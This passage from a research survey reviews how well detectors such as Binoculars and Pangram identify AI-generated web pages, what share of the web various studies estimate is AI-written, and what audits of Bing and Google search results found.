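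Combining several pages per site lowered the false negative rate most. With one page per site, DeGenTWeb missed 15.2% of AI-dominant sites. Without the filters for length, prose and repetition, it missed 13.7% and its false positive rate rose to 1.7%. Mistakes still seem to cluster on particular sites. A single threshold on Binoculars' score correctly classifies 87% of the pages on AI-dominant sites. If errors on different pages were independent, a majority vote over 15 such pages would miss about one site in 4,500, but DeGenTWeb missed about one in 65. Some false positives also affected whole sites. For example, the system flagged htmlbible.com, which hosts the Bible, because that text appears so often in language models' training data that they predict it easily.

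DeGenTWeb left at least two thirds of the sites in the Common Crawl sample unclassified because they had fewer than 15 usable pages. This should matter little for content farms, which publish far more than 15 articles, but it excludes many small business and personal sites.

### Newer models

The low error rates apply to older models such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Wix overhauled its site builder in September 2026, and He and Govindan used the new version to generate 67 sites. DeGenTWeb detected none of them. The median page on these sites had a Binoculars score of 0.97, compared with 0.86 for the Wix sites from April 2025.

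The researchers then generated seven sites with each of nine models released in 2026. All the sites written by three OpenAI models (GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol), Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 escaped detection. The false negative rate was 86% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and between 0% and 29% for MiniMax M2.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2. Seven sites per model is a small sample, but chance is unlikely to explain why all 35 sites from the first five models were missed. Binoculars relies on AI-generated text being easier to predict than human text, and this difference has almost disappeared for these models. The best of the other open-source detectors still missed 43% of the new Wix sites.

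The researchers ran Pangram on 660 of the new Wix blog posts and 660 pages from 2014, and it classified all 1,320 correctly. Binoculars would have misclassified at least 37.5% of them even with the best possible threshold. Although Pangram made no errors on the 660 human-written pages, its true false positive rate could still be as high as about 0.45%. A larger test by Visokay and colleagues narrows this range considerably. In that test, Pangram 4 flagged two of 20,100 pages archived before 2022, when hardly anyone was publishing AI-generated text.

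Trained detectors can also fail on new models. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, had 23 model versions rewrite 4,000 scientific abstracts from before ChatGPT. They trained detectors only on rewrites by earlier models from the same company, to match the situation of a detector's maker on the day a new model comes out. They set each detector to flag 1% of human-written abstracts.

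For 18 of the 20 model versions that had predecessors, the detectors caught at least 85% of the rewrites. They caught only 26.6% for GPT-5 and 3.8% for Muse-Glimmer, a model from Meta. These two versions differed most in vocabulary from their nearest predecessors. Detectors trained on the new model's own output caught a median of 99.9%. Retraining can therefore restore a detector's performance, but only after its maker has collected text from the new model.

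Adding more training data did not remove the trade-off between missing AI-generated text and flagging human writing. Nakajima and Mizuno ran 23 detectors, one for each version, and flagged any abstract that at least one detector flagged. This caught nearly every rewrite but also flagged 11.9% of human-written abstracts. A single detector trained on all 23 versions flagged only 0.8% of human-written abstracts but missed a third of the Muse-Glimmer rewrites. Pangram similarly flagged one of 5,000 human-written abstracts but missed most of the Muse-Glimmer rewrites. A rewritten abstract keeps a person's content and some of their wording, so it is probably harder to detect than an article that a model wrote from scratch. Some farms do rewrite, though, including 404 Media's Prototype.Press.

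### Detectors on ordinary web pages

Error rates measured on curated test texts can differ greatly from those on real web pages. Visokay and colleagues also tested a smaller model, publicly released by Pangram Labs, that was set to flag 1% of human-written English text in a benchmark. It flagged 4.5% of English pages from before 2022 and 28.5% of pages that mix English with another language. The false positives clustered on particular domains, so the sites' templates probably caused them, rather than the prose. If 5% of pages were AI-generated, a 4.5% false positive rate would make nearly half of all flags wrong, even if the detector missed no AI-generated pages.

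Pangram's paid and free detectors behave quite differently. Out of 20,100 older pages, the paid detector, Pangram 4, flagged two. The free model flagged 1,593, but neither of those two. A good test result for one detector should not be taken as support for a study that used the other.

All of these detectors are weaker outside English. On a multilingual benchmark, Pangram 4 detected 70.8% of the non-English AI-generated texts, the free Pangram model 36.3% and Binoculars 15.1%. The texts came from models of around 2023, so the figures for current models may differ.

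*Synthetic Sources?* reports the test closest to actual content farms. Pangram and GPTZero both made no mistakes on 200 human-written and 200 AI-generated texts. Allaham and Diakopoulos then took 15 recent articles from each of seven sites that journalists and experts had described as publishing AI slop. Pangram classified 72 of these 105 articles as fully or partly AI-generated and missed the other 33 (31.4%). GPTZero missed 32.

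These false negative rates are accurate only if every article was AI-generated, which Allaham and Diakopoulos could not verify. The detectors gave conflicting results on 19 articles, and both classified another 23 as human-written. If people wrote those 23, Pangram missed 10 of the other 82, or about 12%. But some of the 23 may be AI-generated articles that both detectors missed. Visokay and colleagues found that Binoculars and the free Pangram model missed the same texts more often than chance would predict. Pangram's true false negative rate on these sites is probably between 12% and 31%, much worse than its perfect score on the benchmark.

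### What it costs to check

He and Govindan spent about $100 to run Pangram on 1,320 pages. At that rate, screening 100,000 sites at 15 pages each would cost over $100,000. Binoculars did the same job for about $300 on a rented graphics processor, so they used it for their main results, even though it would miss text from the newest models.

General-purpose models have since become a third option. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a text and a simple prompt asking whether a person or an AI had written it. On 36,427 documents from 24 benchmarks, Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the fully AI-generated texts, the same share as Pangram 4.1. Gemini wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human-written documents, and Pangram flagged none. One author works for Pangram Labs, which has no commercial reason to favour this result.

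GPT-6.1 Sol did about as well as Pangram 4.1 and costs $27 per 1,000 documents, compared with $376 at Pangram's list price. At these prices, checking 100,000 sites would cost about $40,000 with Sol and $560,000 with Pangram, assuming their pages are as long as the test documents, which averaged about 750 words. The Pangram figure is much higher than He and Govindan's estimate because they paid only about eight cents a page.

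A small classifier trained for one kind of text costs much less. *SlopShape* (2026) describes one that separates businesses' unedited AI-generated blog posts from human-written ones almost perfectly at almost no cost. The test covered five models, and Nakajima and Mizuno's results suggest that such a classifier would need retraining whenever a new model's vocabulary shifts. A search engine could manage this because it can generate training text with each new model and pays for its own computing rather than a detector company's list price. Cost therefore does not explain why it would leave AI-generated pages in its results. A better explanation is that even a perfect detector would flag a plumber's helpful AI-generated pages along with the egg site.

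### Signals beyond the text

Google researchers have described a way for video platforms to separate mass producers of AI content from other users of AI. Search Engine Journal covered the work in June 2026 in *Google Research Shows How AI Spam Can Be Detected*, but the article only speculates that Google could use similar methods on web text.

In *Scalable Detection of Adversarial Synthetic Slop and Coordinated Media Abuse*, Mathur, Liu and colleagues describe a system that looks for groups of channels that one operator probably controls. They take this approach because generative AI can produce endless versions of the same video that differ too much for a duplicate check to match them. The system links accounts through records that only the platform has, such as how the accounts use its programming interfaces, when they are active and what metadata AI tools have left in their files.

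A separate component scores the content by comparing the meaning of titles, descriptions and transcripts to find stories that follow the same template, and by measuring how fast a channel uploads and how soon it published its first video. A version of Google's Gemini model, given extra training, then evaluates each channel. The system targets a group only if the accounts appear to be connected and their content is similarly synthetic. This protects individual creators who use the same AI tools as a spammer.

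The content component's automatic decisions against channels were right 95% of the time, both for videos of stories read by a synthetic voice and for AI-generated sexual material. They caught 83% of the violations in the first category and 68% in the second. The whole system does better than this component alone, with people or later checks overturning fewer than 1% of the system's decisions, though this figure leaves out errors that nobody noticed.

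Google's research site lists two other abstracts under the same title. Liu, Tan and Liu (2026) report a false positive rate below 0.05% on 16,250 candidate channels a week, or at most about eight channels a week. Liu, Orten and colleagues (2026) describe a system already in use, which removed 50,000 groups containing 130,000 channels in six months. The average group had 2.6 channels, so most groups must be small. The abstracts also give different figures for staff time saved, more than 1,100 hours a week in one and about 83 in the other, so they may describe different versions or stages of the system.

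Mathur, Zhao and colleagues, in *The Synthetic Gap*, add more signals of common control, including device fingerprints and the network an upload came from. Their example is channels that all run the same operating system version and upload within the same five seconds. They report that in early use the system shortened investigations compared with workflows involving human analysts, but they give no figures.

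Google has less of this information about websites, because most publishers do not upload their pages to it. It can still track how fast a site grows and which sites share an AdSense account, but most of the AI-dominant sites that He and Govindan examined did not use AdSense.

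## How much of the web is AI-generated

Several groups have run detectors over large samples of the web, and their estimates of the AI-generated share for 2025 and 2026 range from 10% to 50%. The estimates differ so much mainly because some groups counted every page in a web archive, however old, while others counted only new pages, new articles or whole sites. In 2022 a report from Europol, the European Union's police agency, estimated that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025). All of the groups' estimates are well below that.

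### Counting everything in the archive

Visokay and colleagues made the largest count, which covered 5,118,347 pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots between January 2019 and August 2026. They estimate that 23.6% of pages in the last snapshot contained text that an AI model had written or revised. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

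A simple random sample would include very few pages from prominent sites, because nearly all domains are obscure. The researchers therefore ranked the domains in each snapshot by PageRank, divided them into six tiers and sampled the upper tiers more heavily, including all of the roughly 900 domains in the top tier. They drew pages at random within each domain and weighted the results to match the number of pages in each tier. They kept only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, about 80 English words, after software had removed menus and other template text. Only 58% of the pages that Common Crawl had saved met this requirement.

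The researchers ran Open Pangram, the free model from Pangram Labs, on every page and Binoculars on the English ones. They then corrected for the detectors' mistakes. In its simplest form, the correction turns the share of flagged pages q into an estimate of the true share p:

p = (q − f) / (1 − m − f)

Here f is the false positive rate and m is the false negative rate. The researchers used a more elaborate statistical model, in which f varies with a page's language, length, domain ending and tier. They estimated f mainly from the 30 snapshots taken before 2022, when almost any flagged page must be a false positive, and m from collections of known AI-generated text.

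The model's estimate for August 2026 is 22.9% to 24.4%, but the real uncertainty is wider. A rise in flags after 2021 can mean either that AI-generated text has spread or that the detector is flagging more human writing, and the data are not enough to tell which. This estimate depends on the assumption that the detectors' error rates changed once, at the end of 2021, and then stayed the same. When the researchers let the false positive rate drift gradually in a small pilot, the final estimate ranged from 9% to 22%. The bottom of that range is hard to believe because commercial Pangram detectors, which flag almost no old pages, also show a steep rise.

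In recent snapshots, Binoculars flagged only 8% to 13% of the pages that Open Pangram flagged, so the estimate depends almost entirely on Open Pangram.

Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) used the same free detector and got a much lower figure. It sampled 10,000 English-language pages at random from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots between January 2021 and July 2026. In the July 2026 sample, the detector flagged 10% of pages as showing significant signs of AI writing or editing. That share is uncorrected, but the detector flagged only about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, so false positives account for little of it.

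As a check, they ran a commercial detector, Pangram 3.3, on 62,370 of the pages. The two detectors agreed on 96% of them, but much of that agreement would be expected by chance, since both classed the great majority of pages as human-written. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement. The detectors disagreed about many individual pages but gave similar overall shares of AI-generated pages.

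The language of the pages also changed in ways that can be counted without a detector. On pages published after ChatGPT's release, Bestvater and colleagues found that em dashes rose from 5.8 per 10,000 words in early 2023 to 11.2 in early 2026, and constructions like "it's not just X, it's Y" rose from 0.9 to 2.4. Words that models use unusually often, such as "delve" and "tapestry", doubled in frequency by early 2024 and then levelled off, while the share of flagged pages kept climbing. Newer models probably use those words less often, so a word list would have been a poor way to track the growth of AI-generated text.

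### Counting what is new

Web crawls include pages written before ChatGPT's release, so the share of AI-generated text is much higher among new pages. In the July 2026 sample, Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI in 35% of the pages dated after ChatGPT's release. Only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date in their code, so this figure comes from at most 1,500 pages. Dated pages are probably more often news stories and blog posts than product listings or contact pages.

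Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) also estimated about 35% in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, but for the middle of 2025. They drew monthly samples of addresses that the Internet Archive had first saved between August 2022 and May 2025, with no more than one address per site. They took the longest paragraph from each page, discarded the page if that paragraph had fewer than 100 words or was not in English, and ran version 3 of Pangram's commercial detector on the rest. Pages count as new if they are new to the archive, even if they are old pages that the archive found late. Pew Research Center describes the two results as broadly in line. But the share of AI-generated text kept rising in the year between them, so if both had measured the same thing correctly, the results should have differed.

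Estimates of the AI-generated share are highest for articles. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* (2026), by the search marketing firm Graphite, covers 55,400 English articles in Common Crawl published between January 2020 and March 2026. Graphite averaged the results of three detectors. For Pangram and Copyleaks, it classed an article as primarily AI-generated when the detector attributed more than half of it to AI, and for GPTZero, when the detector labelled it AI or mixed. The share of primarily AI-generated articles reached 35.9% within a year of ChatGPT's release and 48% within two. It was 49.6% in the first quarter of 2025 and 49.9% a year later.

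Detector errors hardly affect this result. Graphite measured an average false positive rate of 1.7% on articles from before ChatGPT and an average false negative rate of 1.1% on articles it had generated with three recent models. Correcting for those rates with the formula above changes the estimate from 49.9% to 49.6%. The choice of articles probably matters more. Graphite included only pages with article markup, code that identifies the type of page for search engines. Publishers who add it tend to care about search traffic, so the sample probably overrepresents the sites most likely to mass-produce articles.

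An earlier version, Graphite's *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans* (2025), reported that AI-generated articles overtook human-written ones in November 2024. It used a single detector, from the software company Surfer, which wrongly flagged 4.2% of articles from before ChatGPT as AI-generated. The later estimates of the AI-generated share are 3.3 points lower on average and no longer show AI ahead in November 2024. In the new data, people still wrote 50.4% of articles in early 2025, and AI-generated articles were ahead only briefly, at 50.9%, in the last quarter of that year.

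The researchers He and Govindan counted sites instead of pages, and classed 7.3% of 117,069 Common Crawl sites as AI-dominant. They estimated each site's start date as the earliest date on which Common Crawl had saved one of its sampled pages. By this measure, AI-dominant sites made up 2.0% of sites from the second half of 2022, 25.0% from the first half of 2025 and 20.9% from early 2026.

He and Govindan call their figures lower bounds because their tests on 2026 models showed that Binoculars misses text from the newest models. Those misses probably also explain the drop in 2026. Although only 2,839 sites date from that period, chance would usually move the share by no more than about 1.5 percentage points, and it fell by four.

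Their count also leaves out sites that switched to AI partway through, unless most of the sampled pages come from after the switch. On 4,774 (14%) of the 34,172 sites with at least four pages from before ChatGPT and four from after, at least three quarters of the later pages scored as more machine-like than three quarters of the earlier ones. When the researchers shuffled the dates at random, an average of only 334 sites met this test. One of the 4,774 sites, employeebenefitscenter.net, kept the same author name and topics throughout, but its later posts were more formulaic and their median length fell from 474 words to 373.

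### The results side by side

| Source | What was counted | Period | Detector | AI-edited text included? | Corrected for errors? | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages with enough text | August 2026 | Open Pangram, Binoculars | Yes | Yes | 23.6% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages with enough text | August 2026 | Open Pangram, Binoculars | Yes | Yes | 32.8% |
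| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages | July 2026 | Open Pangram | Yes | No | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | Open Pangram | Yes | No | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | English pages new to the Internet Archive, one per site | Mid-2025 | Pangram 3 | Yes | No | About 35% |
| Graphite (2025) | New English articles | From November 2024 | Surfer | Only if most of the article | No | Just over half |
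| Graphite (2026) | New English articles | Early 2026 | Pangram, Copyleaks, GPTZero | Mostly only if most of the article | No | 49.9% |
| He and Govindan | English sites first archived in the period | Early 2026 | Binoculars | No | No | 20.9% |

Counting pages and counting sites can give very different answers. Suppose nine restaurants each have a human-written ten-page site, and a tenth site is a farm with 10,000 AI-generated pages. One site in ten is AI-dominant, but 99% of the pages are AI-generated. Dolezal and colleagues took one page per site, so they would count the farm once.

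Whether a count includes AI-edited text seems to matter less, at least for articles. In Graphite's 2026 sample, Pangram found AI-assisted passages in 1.9% of articles, and GPTZero labelled 6.4% as mixed. Detectors don't separate the categories cleanly, though. Visokay and colleagues tested texts that people wrote with a model, and the Pangram detectors flagged at least a quarter of those in which the model wrote less than a quarter of the words.

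The plateau in Graphite's data seems to contradict the faster growth that Visokay and colleagues found, but the two can both be right. Let s be the AI share of all pages in the archive, n the AI share of pages that are new or rewritten, and r the fraction of the archive that is new or rewritten each year. Over a year,

change in s = r × (n − s)

The archive's share keeps rising as long as n is higher than s, even if n stays at 50%. Among English-only pages, s averaged about 9% between early 2023 and early 2025 and rose by 6.7 points a year. If n averaged 35% in that period, roughly in line with Graphite's figures, r was about 26%. Since then s has averaged about 24% and risen by 10.8 points a year, which requires an r of about 42% if n is 50%. It is more likely that AI-generated text has kept spreading on pages that Graphite does not count, such as descriptions of products and services, than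 that the web suddenly began to replace its pages that much faster. Graphite suspects that articles levelled off because publishers found that AI-generated ones did badly in search.

### Why two counts of English pages differ by a factor of three

The table's 10% and 32.8% figures are hard to reconcile. Both are Open Pangram estimates for English pages in Common Crawl in the summer of 2026. The month between them explains about one point of the difference, and correcting for detection errors explains little more. Visokay and colleagues found that Open Pangram missed 28% of AI-generated English texts on a standard benchmark. With that rate and a 1% false positive rate, the correction formula would raise Pew's 10% only to about 13%.

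Most of the gap comes from the pages each group left out. Visokay and colleagues dropped every page with fewer than 500 characters of main text, which excludes login screens, lists of links and nearly empty product pages. Pew Research Center's methodology describes no minimum length, so its sample would include such pages, which have little prose for the detector to flag. If 58% of English pages had enough text and the detector flagged none of the others, 32.8% of the pages with enough text would be 19% of all pages.

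In a similar comparison, Visokay and colleagues calculate that Open Pangram would flag roughly 13% to 19% of all English pages in Common Crawl. That whole range is above Pew's 10%, although they write that it "brackets" Pew's figure. The choice of pages therefore explains 14 to 20 of the 23 points between the two figures, and something else must explain the remaining 3 to 9.

Several differences in method probably contribute. Pew gave the detector the whole body text of each page, which usually includes menus, footers and cookie notices, while Visokay and colleagues gave it only the main text. A few AI-generated paragraphs surrounded by old template text may look mostly human-written. Visokay and colleagues also used a threshold that flagged pages more readily. It flagged 4.5% of old English-only pages, while Pew's threshold of 0.2, chosen to match the results of Pangram 3.3, flagged about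 1% of old web pages.

Some of the pages may also have been in two languages. Visokay and colleagues group pages that mix English with another language separately and estimate a share of 20.2% for them. Adding these to the English-only pages would lower their estimate from 32.8% to about 28%. Pew does not specify how it treated such pages.

The higher figure is a better guide to what people read because it covers only pages with something to read. Pew's 10% fairly describes the archive as a whole, which includes pages people don't search for, such as login screens.

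### Pages that few sites link to

The share of AI-generated and AI-edited text falls steadily as domains become better linked. Visokay and colleagues estimate 11.6% for the top tier, which includes WordPress.org, the Internet Archive, Harvard and the Financial Times, and 27.5% for the lowest tier, which contains nine in ten domains. The difference between tiers barely changes when they adjust for language, length and domain ending. They also estimate 29.5% for .com pages and about 6% for .edu and .gov pages. Pew also found a higher share on .com pages than on .edu and .gov pages, though its estimates were lower.

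The two least-linked tiers account for 78.8% of the growth in the AI-generated share since December 2021, largely because they hold 70.5% of the pages. The share rose by 24 points in these two tiers and by 16 points in the other four, so AI-generated text has spread widely, but about one and a half times as fast among obscure sites as among well-known ones.

Most of these obscure sites are not content farms. Visokay and colleagues' examples include a Swedish rabbit breeder, a dog-walking service in Louisville, a French roofing contractor and a pizza restaurant. The median domain in the two lowest tiers has 9 to 28 pages, depending on the snapshot, while each of the egg site's sister sites has thousands of posts. A few huge farms could still own a large share of the pages, but the researchers did not sort sites by purpose. The 23.6% can include a plumber's page about blocked drains that a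 chatbot tidied up, as well as the egg site's articles.

None of the other samples measures content farms either. He and Govindan's comes closest because they looked at how sites earn money. Fewer than a fifth of their AI-dominant sites used AdSense or Ezoic. If the same holds among the newest sites, no more than about 4% of new sites are AI-dominant and earn money through either network. This estimate leaves out farms that live on affiliate commissions or link sales, and it includes real businesses and hobby blogs that carry ads. It still suggests that content farms are much less common than the headline figures for AI-generated text imply.

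AI-generated pages are concentrated on domains with few inbound links, so a search user who sticks to prominent sites would come across less AI-generated text than the page count suggests. PageRank can be read as the share of time that someone following links at random would spend on each domain. The top tier holds only 4.2% of pages but 30.2% of the PageRank. Weighting each tier by PageRank instead of number of pages lowers the AI share from 23.6% to between 16% and 21%.

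But people often search for things that no prominent site covers. Google has many well-linked pages to choose from for a query about a common illness, but the candidates for a query about the diet of a rare rabbit breed may come mostly from the lowest tiers, where more than a quarter of pages contain AI-generated or AI-edited text. The proportion is probably higher in English. Content farms target narrow queries like this one, so an average for the whole web will understate how much AI-generated text some searchers find.

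## Audits of what search engines return

Researchers audit search engines to find out how much AI-generated text searchers come across. They run a fixed list of queries and save the first ten or twenty results for each. They then use a detector to classify the pages or sites behind those results, and check whether the AI-generated ones rank lower than the rest. The findings depend heavily on which queries the researchers choose.

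### How-to queries on Bing

He and Govindan audited Bing between February and August 2025. They chose Bing over Google partly because its programming interface, unlike Google's, returned the same results as its website. Their 10,000 queries were the titles of random articles on wikiHow, a how-to site. The top twenty results led to 59,046 sites, of which 18,169 had enough prose for DeGenTWeb to classify. DeGenTWeb judges a site by how predictable the text is on 15 of its pages. It classed 2,470 of the 18,169 sites, or 13.6%, as AI-dominant. At least one AI-dominant site appeared in the top ten results for 43.8% of queries and in the top twenty for 63.5%.

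The query figures are much higher than 13.6% because each query has twenty chances to turn up an AI-dominant site. These sites appeared 6.1 times each on average, which makes about 15,000 appearances. If every query returned a full twenty results, that is 7.5% of the 200,000 results, or 1.5 per query. If a is the AI-dominant share of results and the appearances fall at random, the share of queries with at least one among the first k results is

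1 − (1 − a)^k

If AI-dominant sites were spread randomly across queries, 54% of queries would have at least one in the top ten results and 79% would have at least one in the top twenty. The actual figures are lower, so these sites must cluster on some queries. More than a third of queries had none.

The calculation treats sites that DeGenTWeb could not classify as if they were not AI-dominant. These 40,877 sites are 69% of the total, but they appeared only about twice each and account for about 45% of the results. If 13.6% of them were AI-dominant too, the average query would have 2.7 AI-dominant results instead of 1.5. The true share among these sites could be higher or lower, though few content farms would have too little text to classify.

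AI-dominant sites ranked almost as well as other sites. Their median position was 12, compared with 11 for the others, and their average position was 11.7, compared with 11.2. He and Govindan conclude that Bing does not seem to push AI-dominant sites down significantly.

How-to queries suit content farms, as eHow showed, so the share is probably lower for searches about news or a particular company. On the other hand, few of the queries can be data voids, because wikiHow had already covered every subject. Many of the sites are not content farms. In Bing's results, unlike in Common Crawl, AI-dominant sites were about as likely as other sites to have a clear financial motive.

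In an earlier, smaller audit, *Did I Just Browse A Website Written by LLMs?*, He, Govindan and Madhyastha (2025) searched Bing for 2,000 wikiHow titles and found 17,036 sites. They classified 10,232 and flagged 1,019 (9.96%), with no statistically significant difference in rank. Their classifier also flagged 1.2% of sites that Common Crawl had last saved before ChatGPT's release, and correcting for that lowers the share to about 9%. Both audits date from around 2025, so the higher figure of 13.6% in the later one probably reflects a change in method more than a change in Bing. The later audit's filters kept only 31% of sites, compared with 60% in the earlier one, which may have left a set with more of the long, uniform articles that AI-dominant sites publish.

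### Google audits by marketing firms

Most of the large audits of Google come from companies that sell search marketing tools or advice. *AI-Generated Content Does Not Perform In Search*, by the agency Graphite, uses the first two pages of Google results for 31,493 keywords, collected in June 2025. Graphite ran Surfer's AI detector on the English articles in 500-word chunks. The detector classified more than half of the text as AI-generated in 14% of the articles, but in only 7% of those ranked first. Articles rated over 90% AI-generated made up 14.1% of results on productivity and 13.3% on cryptocurrency, but under 5% on food and news.

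Surfer wrongly flags 4.2% of human-written articles, and these errors make up more of the flagged total when the flagged share is small. The correction formula from the web samples lowers the overall share from 14% to about 10% and the first-place share from 7% to about 3%, assuming the error rate is the same at every position. By that estimate, AI-generated articles are about a third as common in first place as in the results overall.

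Graphite also took keywords that returned both kinds of article, picked one of each at random and compared their positions. The human-written articles ranked higher on average, by more than chance would explain. But the firm does not report the size of the gap, which could be a fraction of a position, since a test on thousands of pairs can detect a difference that small.

Graphite's main argument is weaker. It compares the 14% AI-generated share of search results with its estimate that AI now writes about half of new articles, and concludes that AI-generated articles do badly in search. But search results include articles of every age, and people wrote nearly all of the older ones. If 28% of the results dated from the ChatGPT era and half of those were AI-generated, the share would be 14% even if Google had no preference. Graphite does not report how old the ranking articles were.

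The same study found that 18% of the articles cited by ChatGPT and by Perplexity, an AI search engine, were AI-generated. Graphite's 2024 audit, *Pure AI Content Rarely Ranks*, had put the Google share at 12%, but it used a different detector, so the two-point rise is weak evidence of growth. Graphite sells services that help companies win search traffic, and mass-produced articles compete with those services at a lower price. Graphite also suggests that AI drafts that people heavily edit may do better, though it did not test this.

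Originality.ai, which sells the AI detector used in its audit, has the longest series of measurements. For *Amount of AI Content in Google Search Results*, the company chose 500 popular informational keywords, such as "how to screenshot on mac". It looked up the top twenty results for each keyword for every second month since January 2019 and ran its detector on Internet Archive copies of the pages. The share of AI content was 19.10% in January 2025. The study's Hindi edition reports a peak of 19.56% in July 2025 and a fall to 17.31% in September.

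The series starts at 2.27% in February 2019, when there was hardly any AI-generated text on the web, so this is a fair estimate of the detector's false positive rate on these pages. The long rise since then is believable, but the short-term movements are much less so. Between 24 September and 28 October 2024 the share jumped from 11.46% to 17.96%. Publishers could not have rewritten that many popular pages in five weeks. Turnover in Google's results could explain the jump only if the new results contained far more AI-generated text than the ones they replaced. *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* found that only 35.7% of the links returned for a query in October 2023 were still there the following March. A change in the detector or the sampling is at least as likely an explanation, and the company mentions neither.

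Ahrefs has published two audits using an AI detector that it sells to marketers. In *AI-Generated Content Does Not Hurt Your Google Rankings (600,000 Pages Analyzed)*, Ong (2025) analyzed pages from the top twenty results for 100,000 random keywords. The correlation between a page's AI percentage and its position was 0.011, practically zero. The detector classed 4.6% of the pages as entirely AI-generated and found some AI-generated text on 86.5%. Visokay and colleagues' highest estimate for English pages a year later was 32.8%, so people probably wrote a lot of the text that the detector flagged on pages with low AI percentages.

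*Google Doesn’t Punish AI Content; It Punishes Bad Content (331k Pages Studied)* (Law, 2026) examined the top ten results for 100,000 searches in June 2026. About 150,000 pages had enough text to check. Pages that were at least 80% AI-generated made up 8.4% of first-place results, and their share rose fairly steadily to 11.7% in tenth place. Search Engine Journal's *Google Search Results Still Rank Heavily AI-Flagged Pages* notes that the two Ahrefs audits used different samples and measures, so their results are not directly comparable.

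The two results conflict less than they seem to. The average AI percentage rises from 27.1% in first place to 30.9% in tenth, but pages at any one position range from 0% to 100%. A rough calculation from Law's figures gives a correlation of about 0.04 between position and AI percentage. Position is therefore almost useless for predicting whether a particular page is AI-generated, even though heavily AI-generated pages are more than a quarter less common in first place than in tenth.

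Google has since made such audits harder. Rijo (2026), in *Google feeds rank trackers swapped results on 8% of pages, Nozzle finds*, reported that Google was giving altered results to Nozzle, a company that checks search rankings automatically. The sites Nozzle was tracking had disappeared from the top ten on 58.6% of the altered pages. Ahrefs' *An update on Google's poisoning of search results* (2026) put the share of altered pages at 5% to 20%, depending on the data provider. Semrush, a competitor of Ahrefs, confirmed the problem to Goodwin (2026), in *Semrush confirms 'poisoned' Google results are impacting SEO tools*. According to *User First Intelligence* (2026), social media and forum sites replace the tracked sites. The problem reportedly began in late summer or September 2026, after all the audits above. An audit that relied on these data would probably undercount articles of all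 kinds, including AI-generated ones.

### A year of product reviews

Complaints about Google's results are older than ChatGPT. Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024) tested these complaints in *Is Google Getting Worse?*, using 7,392 queries of the form "best headphones" or "best anvils". They collected the top twenty results from Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, a privacy service that passes on Google's results, in August 2022 and then about every two weeks from October 2022 to September 2023. They counted affiliate links, measured how repetitive the text was, and sorted the most frequent sites by hand into classes such as magazines, review farms and spam, but did not run an AI detector.

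Pages with affiliate links made up 29% of the results on Startpage and 42% on Bing, but only 2.35% of a large collection of web pages. Some of that gap comes from the queries, since people who search for "best anvil" want product reviews. But affiliate pages made up only 18% of the results from a simple term-based search engine run on the same collection. Bevendorff and colleagues suggest this is partly because publishers tune their pages for the ranking systems of Google and Bing.

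Higher-ranked pages also had more affiliate links and more repetitive text on average. The correlation between position and the number of affiliate links was −0.99, but Bevendorff and colleagues first averaged all the pages at each position, which removes the differences between individual pages. They stress that affiliate links cannot predict where a single page will rank. The −0.99 is therefore not directly comparable with Ong's 0.011.

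Over the year, spam sites usually disappeared quickly, often after one of Google's ranking updates, while review farms lasted longer. Affiliate pages gradually returned between updates. By the end, Google's results had somewhat less affiliate spam than at the start, and the affiliate link count on Bing's worst pages had fallen by almost 70% since February. But the vocabulary of the pages became less varied on all the engines. The answer to the study's title question is therefore mixed, at least for product reviews before AI-generated text was common.

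*Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* followed Google's results from October 2023 to September 2024, a period with three core updates and two spam updates. The average quality of the domains it returned hardly changed, though the researchers warn that an average can hide changes on particular kinds of query. *The enshittification of online search?* (2025) compared Google, Bing and Apple on coding questions, using the number of trackers on the first result and the position of the first Stack Overflow page. Bing's results were the most private. Neither study measured AI-generated text, and the researchers in the second note a lack of reliable long-term assessments of search quality.

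### Whether Bing and Google differ

| Source | Engine and date | Queries | What the detector judged | AI-generated share | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and Govindan | Bing, February to August 2025 | 10,000 how-to titles | Sites (Binoculars) | 13.6% | Average 11.7, against 11.2 for other sites |
| He and colleagues | Bing, published 2025 | 2,000 how-to titles | Sites (Binoculars) | 9.96% | No significant difference |
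| Graphite | Google, June 2025 | 31,493 keywords in ten categories | Articles (Surfer) | 14% | 7% in first place |
| Originality.ai | Google, September 2025 | 500 popular informational keywords | Pages (its own) | 17.31% | Not reported |
| Ong | Google, published July 2025 | 100,000 random keywords | Pages (Ahrefs) | 4.6% (entirely AI) | Correlation 0.011 |
| Law | Google, June 2026 | 100,000 searches | Pages (Ahrefs) | 8.4% to 11.7% (at least 80% AI) | Rarer near the top |

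The shares in the table cannot show which engine returns more AI-generated text, because the Bing audits count sites and the Google audits count pages. An AI-generated article on a mostly human-written site therefore counts toward the Google share but not the Bing share. Each group also used its own queries, and the detectors differ in how readily they flag human writing as AI-generated.

Google and Bing look more alike when the gaps in position are measured relative to the length of the list. For Google, Law's figures imply an average position of about 5.8 for pages that are at least 80% AI-generated and 5.5 for the rest, a gap of 0.3 in a list of ten. On Bing the gap was 0.5 in a list of twenty, which is about the same proportion. He and Govindan conclude that Bing hardly pushes AI-dominant sites down, and Law thinks that Google demotes bad pages rather than AI-generated ones. Graphite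 found a larger difference for first place, so Google may be stricter there.

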